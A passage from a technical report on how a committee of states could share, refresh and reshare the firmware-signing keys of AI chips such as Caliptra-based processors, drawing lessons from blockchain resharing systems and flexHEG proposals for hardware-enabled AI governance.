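Splitting the key afresh has a related problem. Mithril lets an owner split an existing key without changing its public key, but del Pino, Celi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mithril* that a thief who has every part except one gets an approximate copy of the key. They estimate that this reduces security by 7 to 12 bits, which makes an attack about a hundred to four thousand times easier. If a committee repeated the split every quarter, the thief could collect a new approximation each time and average out the errors, so the security losses would probably add up.

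| Protocol | Committee size | Shares | Refresh with the same public key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kao's protocol | Tested with up to 45 holders | Full field | Sketched |
| TALUS | No fixed limit | Full field | Should work, but doesn't reset the signature limit |
| Quorus | No fixed limit | Full field | Should work |
| Mithril | Up to about 8 holders | Small | Not among its planned features |

### LMS and its counter

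LMS is a standardised signature scheme that relies only on a hash function. Its private key is a large set of one-time keys, which form the numbered leaves of a tree of hashes. The root is the public key. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, the specification of an open security processor for data-centre chips, accepts LMS signatures in which the path from leaf to root takes 360 bytes. This path consists of fifteen 24-byte hashes, so the tree has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 leaves, and the key can sign that many times.

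In this version, each leaf has 51 secret values. The signer hashes each value between 0 and 15 times, depending on the message, and publishes the results. The chip continues hashing each result until the total reaches 15, then checks that the final values lead to the root. If a signer uses the same leaf for two messages, an attacker can take the less-hashed result for each value, hash it further as needed, and, with some searching, forge a signature on a third message.

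Holders of a hash-based signing key can't sign by hashing their shares separately and adding the results, because the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. Kondi and colleagues remark in *Pebble* that hash-based schemes offer little structure for efficient threshold signing. Holders can share and refresh a stored LMS key like any other file, but to sign with it they must either rebuild it on one machine or jointly compute several hundred hashes of secret values, which is slow.

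A dealer could get around this by preparing the signatures in advance. For each leaf, the dealer computes all 16 stages of all 51 values and splits every result with Shamir's method. To sign, the holders release only their shares of the 51 results the message requires. Ordinary refresh and resharing work on these shares. Each holder needs about 20 KB per leaf, or 640 MB for the whole tree, but a thousand leaves would be plenty for quarterly releases. The scheme's weakness is that the dealer knows the entire key.

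The committee must also never use a leaf twice. Two quorums of a 5-of-9 committee may share only one member. If that member is hostile, the quorums can sign different firmware with the same leaf even though no honest member has used it twice, much as in Jo's attack on TALUS. To prevent this, the committee could give each of its 126 possible quorums 260 leaves of its own. If at most four members are hostile, every quorum has at least one honest member, who can refuse to reuse a leaf.

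At a handover, the new committee must inherit both the shares and the exact record of used leaves. Every LMS signature contains its leaf number, so the new members can compare the record with published releases. They can't see signatures that the old committee abandoned halfway or never released, and those leaves count as used too. Since skipping leaves is harmless, the new committee could discard a block of them to allow for honest mistakes. Restoring the record from an old backup is dangerous because the committee would use some leaves again.

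### Caliptra's two signatures

CHIPS Alliance (2025) intends Caliptra for data-centre processors, including GPUs. Google and Microsoft have committed to using it in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Each Caliptra 2.x firmware release has a header with two pairs of signatures, one pair from the manufacturer and one from the chip's owner. Each pair has an ECDSA signature on the standard P-384 curve and either an LMS or an ML-DSA-87 signature, depending on a fuse setting.

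According to the CHIPS Alliance specification, the chip first checks the manufacturer's ECDSA signature and rejects the firmware if it is invalid. It then checks the manufacturer's LMS or ML-DSA signature, and repeats both steps for the owner's pair. A committee that took over the manufacturer's role would therefore have to hold and reshare two keys.

| Key | What the old holders reshare | What else changes at a handover |
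|---|---|---|
| ECDSA P-384 | One 48-byte number | New auxiliary keys; unused prepared numbers deleted |
| ML-DSA-87 | 3,840 small numbers | Unused masks deleted; signature count passed on |
| LMS | 816 values for each prepared leaf | Exact record of used leaves passed on |

A thief needs a quorum's shares of both keys, but losing either key ends all updates. If the same nine holders each keep their shares of both keys on one machine, a single break-in exposes both shares, so the second key adds little protection against theft. Using separate machines, or a different committee for each key, would help more.

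States could also begin by sharing only the ECDSA key, while the manufacturer keeps the ML-DSA key in a hardware security module. Neither side could then release firmware alone. The states would need only threshold ECDSA, which is far more mature than threshold ML-DSA, although much of the existing software is written for Bitcoin's curve and would have to be adapted to P-384. A manufacturer with a large quantum computer could defeat this arrangement by deriving the ECDSA key and signing alone.

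A manufacturer that expects to split the second key later should choose ML-DSA-87 over LMS when it sets the fuses. It can split an ML-DSA key over the full field at any time without changing the public key, so it can wait to do so until the threshold protocols have withstood more attacks.

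## Systems that reshare keys in service

The best-documented experience with resharing comes from blockchain projects, where machines join and leave the group that holds a key while users keep checking signatures with the same public key. The Internet Computer, a network that runs programs on many separate blockchains, has reshared its keys automatically for years. The random-number service drand reshares its key when its membership changes. Oasis and Obol have published designs that show what worries the people who run these groups.

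### Groth's one-message resharing

The Internet Computer's machines work in committees called subnets. Each subnet has its own BLS signing key, and users check its answers with the matching public key. According to Internet Computer's *Subnet Keys and Subnet Signatures*, most earlier protocols for creating such a key either fail when messages are late or can no longer produce signatures after a single machine crashes. DFINITY, the foundation that develops the network, therefore built its own. A user of its forum asked how the shares can change while the public key stays fixed, and the answer in *What mechanism ensures that a Subnet's public key is fixed?* was a link to Jens Groth's *Non-interactive distributed key generation and key resharing* (2021).

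In Groth's protocol, each old holder splits its share with a random polynomial, as in plain resharing, but publishes a single message, called a dealing. The dealing contains commitments to the polynomial, an encrypted sub-share for each new holder, and proofs that the encrypted values match the commitments. Anyone can check the proofs without decrypting anything. If the proofs are valid, every new holder has a correct sub-share, so the committee needs no accusations or replies. The new holders can be offline while the old ones publish.

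Proofs about an encrypted number x are efficient if the encryption hides it in the form gˣ, but a recipient who decrypts gˣ still has to find x. Groth solves this by cutting each sub-share into small pieces. In the earlier handover to a 3-of-5 committee, old holder 1 sent new holder 3 the sub-share 14, which is 3·4 + 2. New holder 3 would decrypt 64³ = 9 and 64² = 79 and find the 3 and the 2 by trying the exponents from 0 to 3. The pieces fit the commitments, because 9⁴·79 and 64¹⁴ are both 23 modulo 103. Outsiders never see the 9 or the 79, so they rely on two proofs, one that the encrypted pieces combine correctly and another that each piece is small enough to find. On the Internet Computer, a sub-share of about 255 bits becomes 16 pieces of 16 bits, so the recipient searches among 65,536 values for each piece.

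The machines then use their blockchain to agree on one set of valid dealings from t old holders. They compare each dealer's first commitment with the public record of that dealer's share to catch any dealer that split a different number.

Groth's encryption lets a holder keep one public key for receiving messages while regularly updating the private key. Someone who steals the updated private key can't decrypt recorded messages from before the update but can decrypt later ones, so a holder who has expelled an intruder still needs a new key pair.

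*Chainlink DKG*, a protocol that Breidenbach, Cachin and colleagues published in July 2026, also separates dealers from recipients, so a committee can pass a key to machines that take no part in the protocol.

### A new set of shares every few minutes

The Internet Computer divides time into epochs of several hundred rounds. According to the Internet Computer's *Evolution & scaling*, the first block of each epoch contains the key material for that epoch and the next. The machines in a subnet reshare its key once per epoch, even if the membership is unchanged. Many subnets use epochs of 500 rounds. *Subnet Management*, a forum thread about the subnet that governs the network, reports that its minimum delay per round was cut to 0.3 seconds, in line with the other subnets. At that setting, an epoch of 500 rounds lasts at least two and a half minutes.

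The network has been live since May 2021 (Pignolet 2023, conference talk). Each subnet keeps the same public key permanently, so the oldest keys have probably been in use for about five and a half years and been reshared hundreds of thousands of times.

Such short periods give less protection than they seem to, because resharing doesn't remove an intruder. The network upgrades its software about once a week, which is the closest it comes to regular cleaning, and even that may leave an intruder in place. The limit on compromised machines therefore has to hold for at least a week, not just a few minutes.

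Fast resharing helps protect against machines that have left. Internet Computer's *Chain-key cryptography* describes the shares of removed machines as "useless", which is true of a single share but not of a quorum of shares from the same epoch. If two machines leave a month apart, their final shares come from different epochs and can't be combined. The two machines would have shares that combine only if the one that left later also kept an older share from when both were in service.

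Subnets of at least 34 machines hold the production keys for signing transactions on other blockchains, such as Bitcoin, and subnets of 13 hold the test keys. The protocols work as long as fewer than a third of a subnet's machines are faulty, which means at most 11 of 34. A restarted machine resumes from a record that at least two thirds of the machines, or 23 of 34, must sign.

A change in membership can alter these thresholds. On 13 November 2023, a vote added a 34th machine to a subnet of 33, which raised the number of shares needed for its random values from 11 to 12. The increase triggered a bug that had been in the software for almost a year. The machines stopped accepting enough valid shares, and the subnet stalled.

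### Votes and a standby committee

Anyone who has staked the network's tokens can vote on which machines join or leave a subnet. Machines are often replaced because they keep failing. Reviewers check whether the proposed holders are independent. Lorimer, in *Subnet Management*, voted against a new set of machines for the governance subnet partly because it included pairs from linked providers, and the rules allow only one machine from each such group.

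If an ordinary subnet stops and can't recover, a coordinator prepares a restart file and the token holders vote on it. The voting system runs on the governance subnet, so if that one stops, all the providers with machines in it have to coordinate a restart by hand. DFINITY keeps three machines there to help with that recovery, as its staff explained in *Subnet Management*.

The committee that holds each production key also reshares it to a second committee, a backup subnet that can take over signing if the main one fails. *vetKeys production key and II subnet downtime*, a forum thread from June 2025, documents one such resharing for a new key that helps programs encrypt users' data. DFINITY planned to create the key after a vote on 20 June and to back it up six days later. LaCosta, one of the reviewers, described the three votes this took: to halt the backup subnet, to reshare the keys to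 it, and to restart it. Before the second vote, reviewers could use the thread's instructions to compare the proposed restart file with the subnet's latest state. Lorimer noted that both subnets had 34 machines. The backup subnet also ran the network's login service, so the operation required planned downtime.

A standby committee protects well against loss, but a thief can steal a quorum's shares from either committee. For the earlier 5-of-9 committee with quarterly refresh, adding a second committee of nine would double the risk of theft over ten years, from 5 in 10 million to 10 in 10 million. Backing up every share would increase the risk much more. The second committee must be as trustworthy as the first because it can sign on its own.

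The backup subnet itself failed in May 2024 during a software upgrade. The fault came from a field that developers had added to the request for resharing a key, in preparation for Schnorr keys. One lesson in the network's *Post Mortem* was to stagger the upgrades of subnets that hold the same key, so that one bad version could not stop the main committee and its backup together.

### drand's resharing ceremonies

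drand is run by a group of organisations called the League of Entropy. They jointly sign a value every few seconds and turn each signature into a public random number. Cloudflare, one of the members, lists the ability to add and remove members by resharing among drand's main features. The members schedule a resharing, which they call a ceremony, when somebody wants to join.

drand's main network relaunched on 22 July 2020 (drand, 2020). Two months later, its organisers held a ceremony to add three organisations that had first served on a test network. drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020) shows that the organisers gave 19 days' notice. They began at 14:03 on 23 September, and by 14:15 the machines were admitting the new organisations. The organisers expected no interruption, and the public key stayed the same.

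In May 2023, drand's test network held a ceremony with twelve machines and a threshold of seven. Two of the machines never completed it because of known bugs, drand later explained. The network ran for nine months with ten working shares, so it could lose only three more and keep running, instead of five. At the next ceremony, in February 2024, the organisers hit a series of new bugs and had to abort. Three test networks stopped for about 45 minutes. The main network, which drand (2024) credited with 100% uptime, was not involved.

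A more serious flaw did reach the main network. McClurg (2025), in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*, reports that a member found a vulnerability in the layer of the software that controls each machine, about eight months after it first appeared in version 2 in June 2024. The developers released a fix the next day. McClurg rated the potential impact as very high, but was confident that nobody had exploited the flaw on a major installation, because an attack would have been obvious at once. This reasoning doesn't cover a thief who quietly copied shares.

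drand can also replace a key when it has to. In 2023 it announced the closure of a network called fastnet and launched another, quicknet, as drand lists among that year's events. Users had to switch to the new network's public key, which a chip with a fused key can't do.

### Oasis's design for CHURP

Oasis runs blockchain programs on encrypted data. Its key managers, the machines that supply the encryption keys, each hold the same master secret, so a break-in at one can expose old data. Oasis' *ADR 0023* (July 2025) proposes splitting such secrets with CHURP, the protocol for large committees. The document's status is "Proposed", so it is evidence of what the developers wanted, but not of how well CHURP works in service.

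The owner of the key managers sets the threshold, the time between handovers and a policy on which protected programs may join. Machines that meet the policy apply to join the next committee. If too few apply, the handover is delayed. The owner can later change the interval, the policy and the number of spare shares, but the update request has no field for the threshold. This prevents the owner from lowering the threshold, the most dangerous kind of change, but also from raising it.

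Every applicant has to confirm its new share before the old committee deletes anything. If one doesn't confirm in time, the blockchain clears the attempt and the applicants start again. The first confirmation also sets the checksum that all the others must match, so a hostile applicant could cancel a handover by confirming first with a wrong checksum. The old shares would survive, but the refresh would be late. Oasis relies on its policy to keep such applicants out, and a committee of states has no comparable way to screen its members.

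### Why Obol's operators want resharing

Obol splits an Ethereum validator's signing key among several operators. A validator signs blocks and has a deposit at stake. aragirtas, who led a joint project by Obol and the research group Nethermind, argues for resharing such keys because operators change over time and leaked shares gradually accumulate. The proposed method is plain resharing with proofs that anyone can check. To save fees, one operator posts only a short commitment to a combined proof on the blockchain. The new shares come into use if nobody shows within a set time that the proof is false.

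The proposal is most useful in how it deals with operators who have left, since they no longer have anything at stake and may have kept their old shares. Suppose a 3-of-4 committee has one secretly hostile member. If two others leave over the years and collude with it, the three can compute the key from their original shares, even if the current committee has six members and a threshold of four. The proposed rule therefore lets at most t−f−1 members of any past committee leave, where f is the number of hostile members that the committee must tolerate. If another member wants to leave after that limit is reached, the operators close the validator and withdraw the deposit.

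For nine operators with a threshold of six and two possibly hostile members, the rule allows three departures. The other six founders would have to stay for as long as the validator ran. A 5-of-9 committee of states that made the same assumptions could lose only two founders, and it has no equivalent of closing the validator. It would therefore need good evidence, such as witness accounts, that departing members had destroyed their shares.

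Obol's developers built a way to replace members, but it apparently uses a more conventional protocol than the one in the proposal. Trail of Bits reviewed the code in February 2026 for DV Labs, the company that develops Obol's software, and found nine issues, six of medium severity (*DV Labs Charon Pedersen DKG*, 2026). One was that replacing the entire committee at once produced invalid shares, and another was a missing check on the threshold. A team that had tested only partial changes of membership might not have discovered the first problem until the old operators had erased their shares.

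### From busy networks to a rarely used key

All the failures described here came from software, and none destroyed a key in service. Faults in the Internet Computer and drand were easier to notice because they soon stopped something people were using. Nine governments that refreshed quarterly would run their code only forty times in ten years, and might change the threshold once. The bugs of November 2023 and February 2024 suggest that faults tend to go unnoticed in such rare operations. The committee should rehearse each operation with a disposable key, using the same devices and the same old and new thresholds as in the real handover.

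None of these incidents involved a holder who cheated, so they are little guide to what happens when a holder wants a handover to fail. On the Internet Computer, voters can remove a provider who misbehaves, but no such body has authority over a committee of states. Such a committee is closer to the governance subnet, whose providers have to resolve a failure among themselves.

States would also need to handle software updates differently. On the Internet Computer, machines automatically download and start whatever version the token holders approve. A majority of the voting power could in principle approve a version that sent every share to one place, whatever the threshold. A government that let a supplier update its signing machine automatically would be giving the supplier access to the government's key share, so each government should review and install updates itself.

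Groth's protocol would suit holders who keep their shares offline, because each old holder publishes only one file, which the new holders can collect later. Nine institutions could replace the blockchain with a signed list of accepted files. They would have to adapt the encryption, which Groth designed for BLS keys, to an algorithm that their chips support. Unlike the original, the adapted version would not have been used for years on the Internet Computer.

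People who rarely use a key can also lose their part of it. In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the world's experts on secret sharing, had to cancel the result of its election (Schneier, 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). Decrypting the votes required all three parts of a key, each held by a different trustee, and one trustee had lost theirs. The association could hold the election again with a new key.

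## Committee changes for AI chip update keys

A chip manufacturer has to decide before production how the right to approve firmware can later be transferred, whereas an association can replace a lost election key by telling every voter about the new one. Resharing needs no preparation because the chip keeps the same verification key. Alternatively, the manufacturer can fuse several keys into the chip and let later updates revoke the unwanted ones, or give the chip a rewritable list of the members' separate keys.

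To compare these methods, suppose that seven states, A to G, control an AI chip's firmware, and any five of them can approve a release. G then leaves, H and I join, and the eight members raise the threshold to six, so the committee changes from 5-of-7 to 6-of-8.

### Resharing one key

Five old members split their shares among the eight new ones. For an ECDSA key, they send 40 sub-shares and publish 30 commitments, which takes a few kilobytes. For ML-DSA-87, whose key consists of thousands of numbers, the sub-shares come to about 440 KB.

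The chips don't need to receive anything when the committee changes, because the public key stays the same. A chip that has spent three years in a warehouse accepts the new committee's first release just as a chip in service does.

G still has its old share. Unless at least three of the seven old members erase their old shares, five founders can still sign for every chip ever made, without H or I and without the sixth approval the new rule requires.

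### Spare keys in the fuses

Caliptra, the open security processor for data-centre chips, has room for spare keys. In version 2.1, according to CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer's fuses hold one 384-bit hash that covers two lists. One list has the hashes of four ECDSA keys, and the other has the hashes of either 32 LMS keys or four ML-DSA keys. Every firmware file contains both lists, the two keys that check the manufacturer's signatures, and each key's position in its list. The chip checks the lists against the fused hash and each key against its entry.

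Each key also has its own fuse bit, and setting that bit makes the chip reject the key permanently. Nobody can add a key, because any change to the lists would change their hash.

The hash must cover the spare key before the first chip leaves the factory, long before anyone knows that H and I will join, so somebody has to hold the private half in the meantime. If the original seven states share it as they share the first key, a former quorum has both keys and can still sign after a switch to the spare. If a custodian such as an international organisation holds it, the custodian can sign firmware from the first day, because Caliptra accepts any listed key that nobody has revoked. In both cases, the spare has to reach the new committee by resharing.

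Spare keys therefore work best as an addition to resharing. Nobody needs a spare until the change, so its shares can stay in sealed devices from the moment the states create them. This sealed storage is better evidence against hidden copies than a state can offer for a share it uses every quarter. The spare's public key can stay secret too, since the chip's list contains only its hash, from which even a quantum computer could not derive an ECDSA private key.

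To complete the change, each chip needs firmware signed with the spare key, a fuse write that revokes the first key, and a full restart. Caliptra can load an update without a full restart only if the update uses the same manufacturer keys as the last full start.

Chips in storage and chips whose operators block the fuse write have not revoked the old key, so they still accept both keys. G and four other founders who kept their old shares can still sign updates for those chips, but their shares are useless for all others.

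Four ECDSA keys allow three changes, since revoking the last one would end all updates. The committee can make more changes because Caliptra requires both an ECDSA signature and a quantum-resistant one. Revoking either key of a pair locks out a former committee that never held the replacement. By changing one key at a time, a committee with four ECDSA and four ML-DSA keys could make six changes. With 32 LMS keys instead of the ML-DSA keys, it could make 34, although LMS keys are hard to split among members. But a former quorum can still produce one of the two signatures, so only the other protects the chip.

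OpenTitan, another open design for a security chip, has similar limits. Its *Root Keys in OTP (Earl Grey)* describes four slots for elliptic-curve keys and four for keys of SLH-DSA, a hash-based algorithm. One slot of each type is for testing and returned devices, which leaves three of each for ordinary use. The factory locks the keys, and afterwards only the record of each key's status can change.

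A manufacturer might also leave some fuses blank for a hash to be chosen later. CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* describes an interface for reading and writing a chip's fuses, and the alliance's reference fuse map has separate areas for key hashes from manufacturing and from production. If a chip had a blank slot for another hash, the eight new members could generate their own key, which G would never have had a share of, and fuse its hash, but whoever could authorise that write could appoint the committee.

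### A list of separate keys

Committee members don't have to share a key if the chip can count their signatures, as in a proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG). In this design, a small guarantee processor monitors an AI chip and can enforce agreed rules, and an enclosure protects both from tampering.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the update procedure. The processor stores the public keys of n authorised signers and a required number k. When an update arrives, the processor hashes it and checks the attached signatures, skipping unknown and repeated signers. It accepts the update as soon as it counts k valid signatures. An update can change the stored keys or k.

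In the example, five of the seven old members sign an update that removes G's key, adds keys for H and I, and raises k from 5 to 6. They exchange no secrets and need no threshold software. They can use any signature algorithm that the chip can check, including hash-based ones, which are awkward to use with a shared key. But the signatures take more space. Six ML-DSA-87 signatures need about 28 KB, compared with less than 5 KB for one signature from a shared key.

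Every chip needs this update, because a chip that misses it may reject later releases. Six of the eight new members sign each release. In 15 of the 28 possible quorums, both H and I sign, so only four signatures come from states on the old list, and an outdated chip needs five. The committee should therefore send the membership update with every release. A chip that has been in storage through several changes must install all the membership updates in order.

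An updated chip ignores G's signature, but an outdated chip still accepts signatures from G and any four other founders. Those five could install their own key list and cut the chip off from the real committee. To prevent this, the founders who stay can replace their keys at each change and destroy the old ones. Once three of the seven old private keys are destroyed, the remaining four can't produce five signatures. Resharing requires the same number of erasures, but with a key list the erasures matter only for chips that missed the update.

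The chip must keep the list in memory that can be updated but not rolled back, because an operator who restored an old copy would put G's key back on the list. OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a design that gives each new set of keys a higher number than the last and protects the set with a code that depends on a secret inside the chip. The old keys stay in place until the chip has successfully started software signed with the new ones, which guards against faulty keys much as a test signature does in a refresh.

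OpenTitan's procedure would be slow for a committee that controls a million chips. The command that unlocks a chip for a new owner includes a random number unique to that chip, so the states would have to sign a million commands. A flexHEG membership update can be one file for all chips.

The most serious weakness of a key list is the program that reads it. On an OpenTitan chip, the manufacturer signs the program that handles the owner's keys, and the chip checks this signature with a key that the factory locked in. Whoever controls the manufacturer's key can sign a version of the program that ignores the list. A key list on an AI chip would have the same weakness if the program that reads it were replaceable. The states could put that program in read-only memory, but then nobody could fix a bug in it. Otherwise, they would also have to control the key that signs the program and reshare it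 whenever their membership changed.

| | Resharing | Spare fused keys | Key list |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each chip must receive | Nothing | Firmware signed with the spare, and a fuse write that revokes the old key | The update that replaces the list |
| What a chip that missed the change accepts | The old and new committees | The old and new committees | The old committee, and the new one only if five founders sign |
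| Where G and four founders can still sign if they kept their old secrets | Every chip | Chips that missed the revocation | Chips that missed the update |
| Number of changes | No fixed limit | Three, or up to six if the committee changes one key at a time | No fixed limit |
| What a signature identifies | The shared key | The fused key | The states that signed |

The spare-key column assumes four ECDSA and four ML-DSA keys.

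### What a single key hides

A release approved through a key list carries the signatures of particular states, while a shared key produces one signature whichever members took part. At each full start, Caliptra records the manufacturer's keys, their positions in the lists and the firmware's security version. An inspector who receives this record can see when a chip has switched to a spare key. Resharing doesn't change the key entries, so the inspector can't tell which committee signed.

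Any quorum can also reshare the key in secret. Suppose A to E meet privately and run the usual procedure to give shares to a second committee. They could set the new threshold to one, which would give each recipient the whole key. Because A to E keep their own shares, the official committee continues to work, and nothing changes in its public commitments or in any chip. The official committee's next refresh doesn't affect the second committee, whose members' shares still combine with one another.

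States with separate keys can collude too, by each giving an outsider a copy of its private key. But anyone who found firmware that the outsider had signed could see that it carried the signatures of A, B, C, D and E. The five might say that someone had stolen their keys, but they would then have little excuse for refusing to replace them. With a single shared key, the signature would not show who was responsible, so F and G would fall under the same suspicion as the others.

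A former quorum can also use Caliptra's version check to block the real committee's firmware. The chip rejects any release whose security version is below a minimum in its fuses, which keeps an operator from reinstalling old firmware with a known flaw. If a former quorum signs a release with a higher number than any genuine one and the minimum rises to match, the chip will reject the committee's firmware until the committee raises its own numbers. If that number is the highest the fuses can express, the committee could match it but could never again raise the minimum to block an old release.

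### Detecting or stopping a former quorum

A public log would make secret approvals easier to detect. The committee would publish a hash of every release it approved, and an inspector would check whether the firmware hash in a chip's start-up record appeared in the log. If it didn't, the committee had never openly approved that firmware. But the log would not stop the firmware from running, and it would help only with chips that the inspector could query. A chip could require proof of a log entry before running any firmware, but Caliptra's read-only program has no such check. If the check were in replaceable firmware, a former quorum could sign a version without it.

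Signing devices could make secret approvals harder. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest keeping each state's private key inside a separate guarantee processor. The processor would number everything it signed and would not sign two conflicting updates. They leave the details to further research. A similar device could hold a share of a common key and take part in a handover only after every member had approved the list of recipients.

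Such devices could also help show that a secret approval does not exist. Petrie and Aarne expect that proving a particular state has not signed an update would require hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains its private key. Ruling out approval by a 5-of-7 committee requires complete records from the devices of only three members. If those records show that none of the three took part, at most four members could have contributed, which is too few. This works only if the three members' shares or keys never existed outside those devices.

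Expiring licences can make chips install updates they have missed. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes AI chips that operate only with a valid licence. Petrie and Aarne propose that each licence state a minimum firmware version, so that an outdated chip has to update before it can use its next licence. If licences lasted three months, a chip could operate for about that long without adopting a membership change. An operator can deliver licences by any channel, so a chip needs no internet connection.

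Storage is also a problem for licences. If a chip measures time by counting its operating cycles, its licence doesn't run down while the chip is off, so an operator could store chips with old firmware and valid licences for later use. Petrie and Aarne recognise this risk and suggest that usage reports might reduce it. A secure clock that keeps running in storage would address it more directly.

For licences to restrain a former quorum, they must also be signed with a key separate from the firmware key. Otherwise, the former quorum could issue its own licences. In addition, the firmware key must be unable to authorise changes to the program that checks licences, or the former quorum could sign firmware that runs without a licence.

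Only revoking the key makes the old shares useless on a chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers what states could do if they don't trust a chip's designer, who might abuse the usual authority to sign firmware. It concludes that "secure key revocation appears needed", and suggests that revoking the manufacturer's key might transfer the power to approve firmware to whoever verifies the agreement. A former quorum presents the same problem as an untrusted designer, because it also has a working key that it should no longer use.

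On a Caliptra chip, the states could prepare for this before production. The manufacturer's fused lists would include its own keys for testing and early production, along with keys the states had generated jointly without anyone ever holding a complete copy. Before delivery, the manufacturer would revoke all its own keys. The states could also keep another spare key, split among different people with a high threshold, in case a quorum misused the main key. With such a spare, MSI could have recovered from the Boot Guard leak on every board that received the revocation.

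This plan is impossible for chips already in use if their lists contain only the manufacturer's keys, because revoking one leaves the manufacturer with the others. The states would have to persuade the manufacturer to split one key of each type among the states and revoke the rest.

### Who may change the members

A single shared key has the same threshold for approving firmware as for choosing the next committee. States may want stricter rules for some decisions than for others, and the flexHEG reports propose several such rules.

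Aarne and Petrie would require every approver to sign each new update, so that any one of them could veto it. They expect the approvers to be major states or blocs, with smaller states perhaps sharing one place. Without a veto, a majority could write rules against one member, for instance by slowing the type of chip it mostly uses. With a veto, however, the rules can only be as strict as the approver most willing to accept risk will allow.

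The alternative is a threshold vote, in which some states may have more votes than others. If an update needed six of eight votes, a state that negotiated three votes for itself would still have a veto.

The veto becomes dangerous when updates expire. Aarne and Petrie want each update to have a limited life, such as three months, so that operators can't keep running old rules. If the approvers fail to agree on the next update in time, every chip locks down. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could therefore disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie let a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the life of the current update without changing it.

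If the states share keys, these two rules need two keys, one with a threshold of seven for updates and another with a threshold of four for extensions. If the seven original states shared a single key with a threshold of four, any four of them could sign a completely new update as well as an extension, because the threshold is the same for every message signed with the key. The chip would have to accept the extension key only on messages that extend an update's life, and the states would have to reshare both keys whenever their membership changed.

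With a key list, the chip can apply both rules to the same seven keys, requiring seven signatures for an update and four for an extension. Petrie and Aarne propose different thresholds for different types of update. Even when a chip has only one owner, OpenTitan uses separate keys to sign software, unlock the chip, and endorse the next owner.

A veto also makes a member nearly impossible to expel. If the update key requires all seven shares, G can block its own removal and keep H and I out. The other six could extend the current firmware indefinitely but couldn't fix a flaw in it.

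The states might prefer a compromise in which five approve firmware but six must approve a change of members. A single shared key can't enforce this, because any five who can sign can also reshare the key. A key list can enforce it if changes to the program that counts the signatures also need six approvals. Otherwise, five states could approve a version that requires only five signatures to change members. Petrie and Aarne suggest a suitable division, with a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for adjusting settings within a fixed range.

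A chip could also refuse certain changes no matter who signed them. Aarne and Petrie doubt that anyone could write a precise rule requiring future updates to treat all states fairly. A rule that no update may lower k would be much easier to check. It would protect new members from a return to the old threshold, but could leave the committee unable to act if several members later withdrew.

Aarne and Petrie describe a deception that the lower threshold for extensions makes possible. All seven states might approve stricter firmware, after which a few of them secretly extend the old version and keep it running in some of their data centres. A chip that never received the stricter version can't detect that it exists. Inspectors could ask chips to report their firmware version, but an operator could move some chips to a secret data centre and claim that they were lost in transit. If the states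 shared the extension key, nobody could tell from the extension which of them had signed it.

Raising the threshold for extensions makes this harder but lets fewer states stop all the chips. With seven states and a threshold of four, it takes four to grant an extension and four to block one. With a threshold of six, any two can block one. A deadlock would do less harm if chips reverted to a permanent, restricted set of rules instead of shutting down. But Petrie and Aarne warn that nobody could fix a security flaw in those rules without the operators' cooperation.

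### What chips could do in late 2026

The flexHEG update procedure was a proposal in 2025, and chips that enforce it can't have been in wide use by late 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026) assessed 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and found that those most needed to verify treaties were the least mature. On-chip metering of computation, including the flexHEG designs for it, still required research and development. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms and another four years to deploy them widely. If full development had begun when the flexHEG reports appeared in April 2025, wide deployment would come in late 2030 at the earliest.

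The use of resharing is harder to rule out. A manufacturer could already have split a firmware key among several holders, and outsiders could learn of it only from the people involved.

Designs for replaceable keys are further along, but they are for chip owners. OpenTitan's chips have a state in which the same owner can replace its keys. CHIPS Alliance's *Device Ownership Transfer* describes support under development for Caliptra that would use one fuse bit for each change of state. Caliptra checks signatures from both the manufacturer and the owner, so a committee of countries could take the owner's place and replace its key when members changed. The manufacturer would keep its own key, and neither could release firmware alone. But the data-centre operator, which the agreement is meant to restrain, would have the chip in its own building, so the transfer procedure would have to withstand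 attacks by the operator.

For chips already sold with only the manufacturer's keys in their fuses, resharing is the only way to bring in a committee and later change its members without relying on the operator to install anything. For a new chip, the states could reshare when members change routinely and save the few revocable keys for a suspected theft or a quorum that broke the rules. They would have to agree on this before the manufacturer set the fuses.
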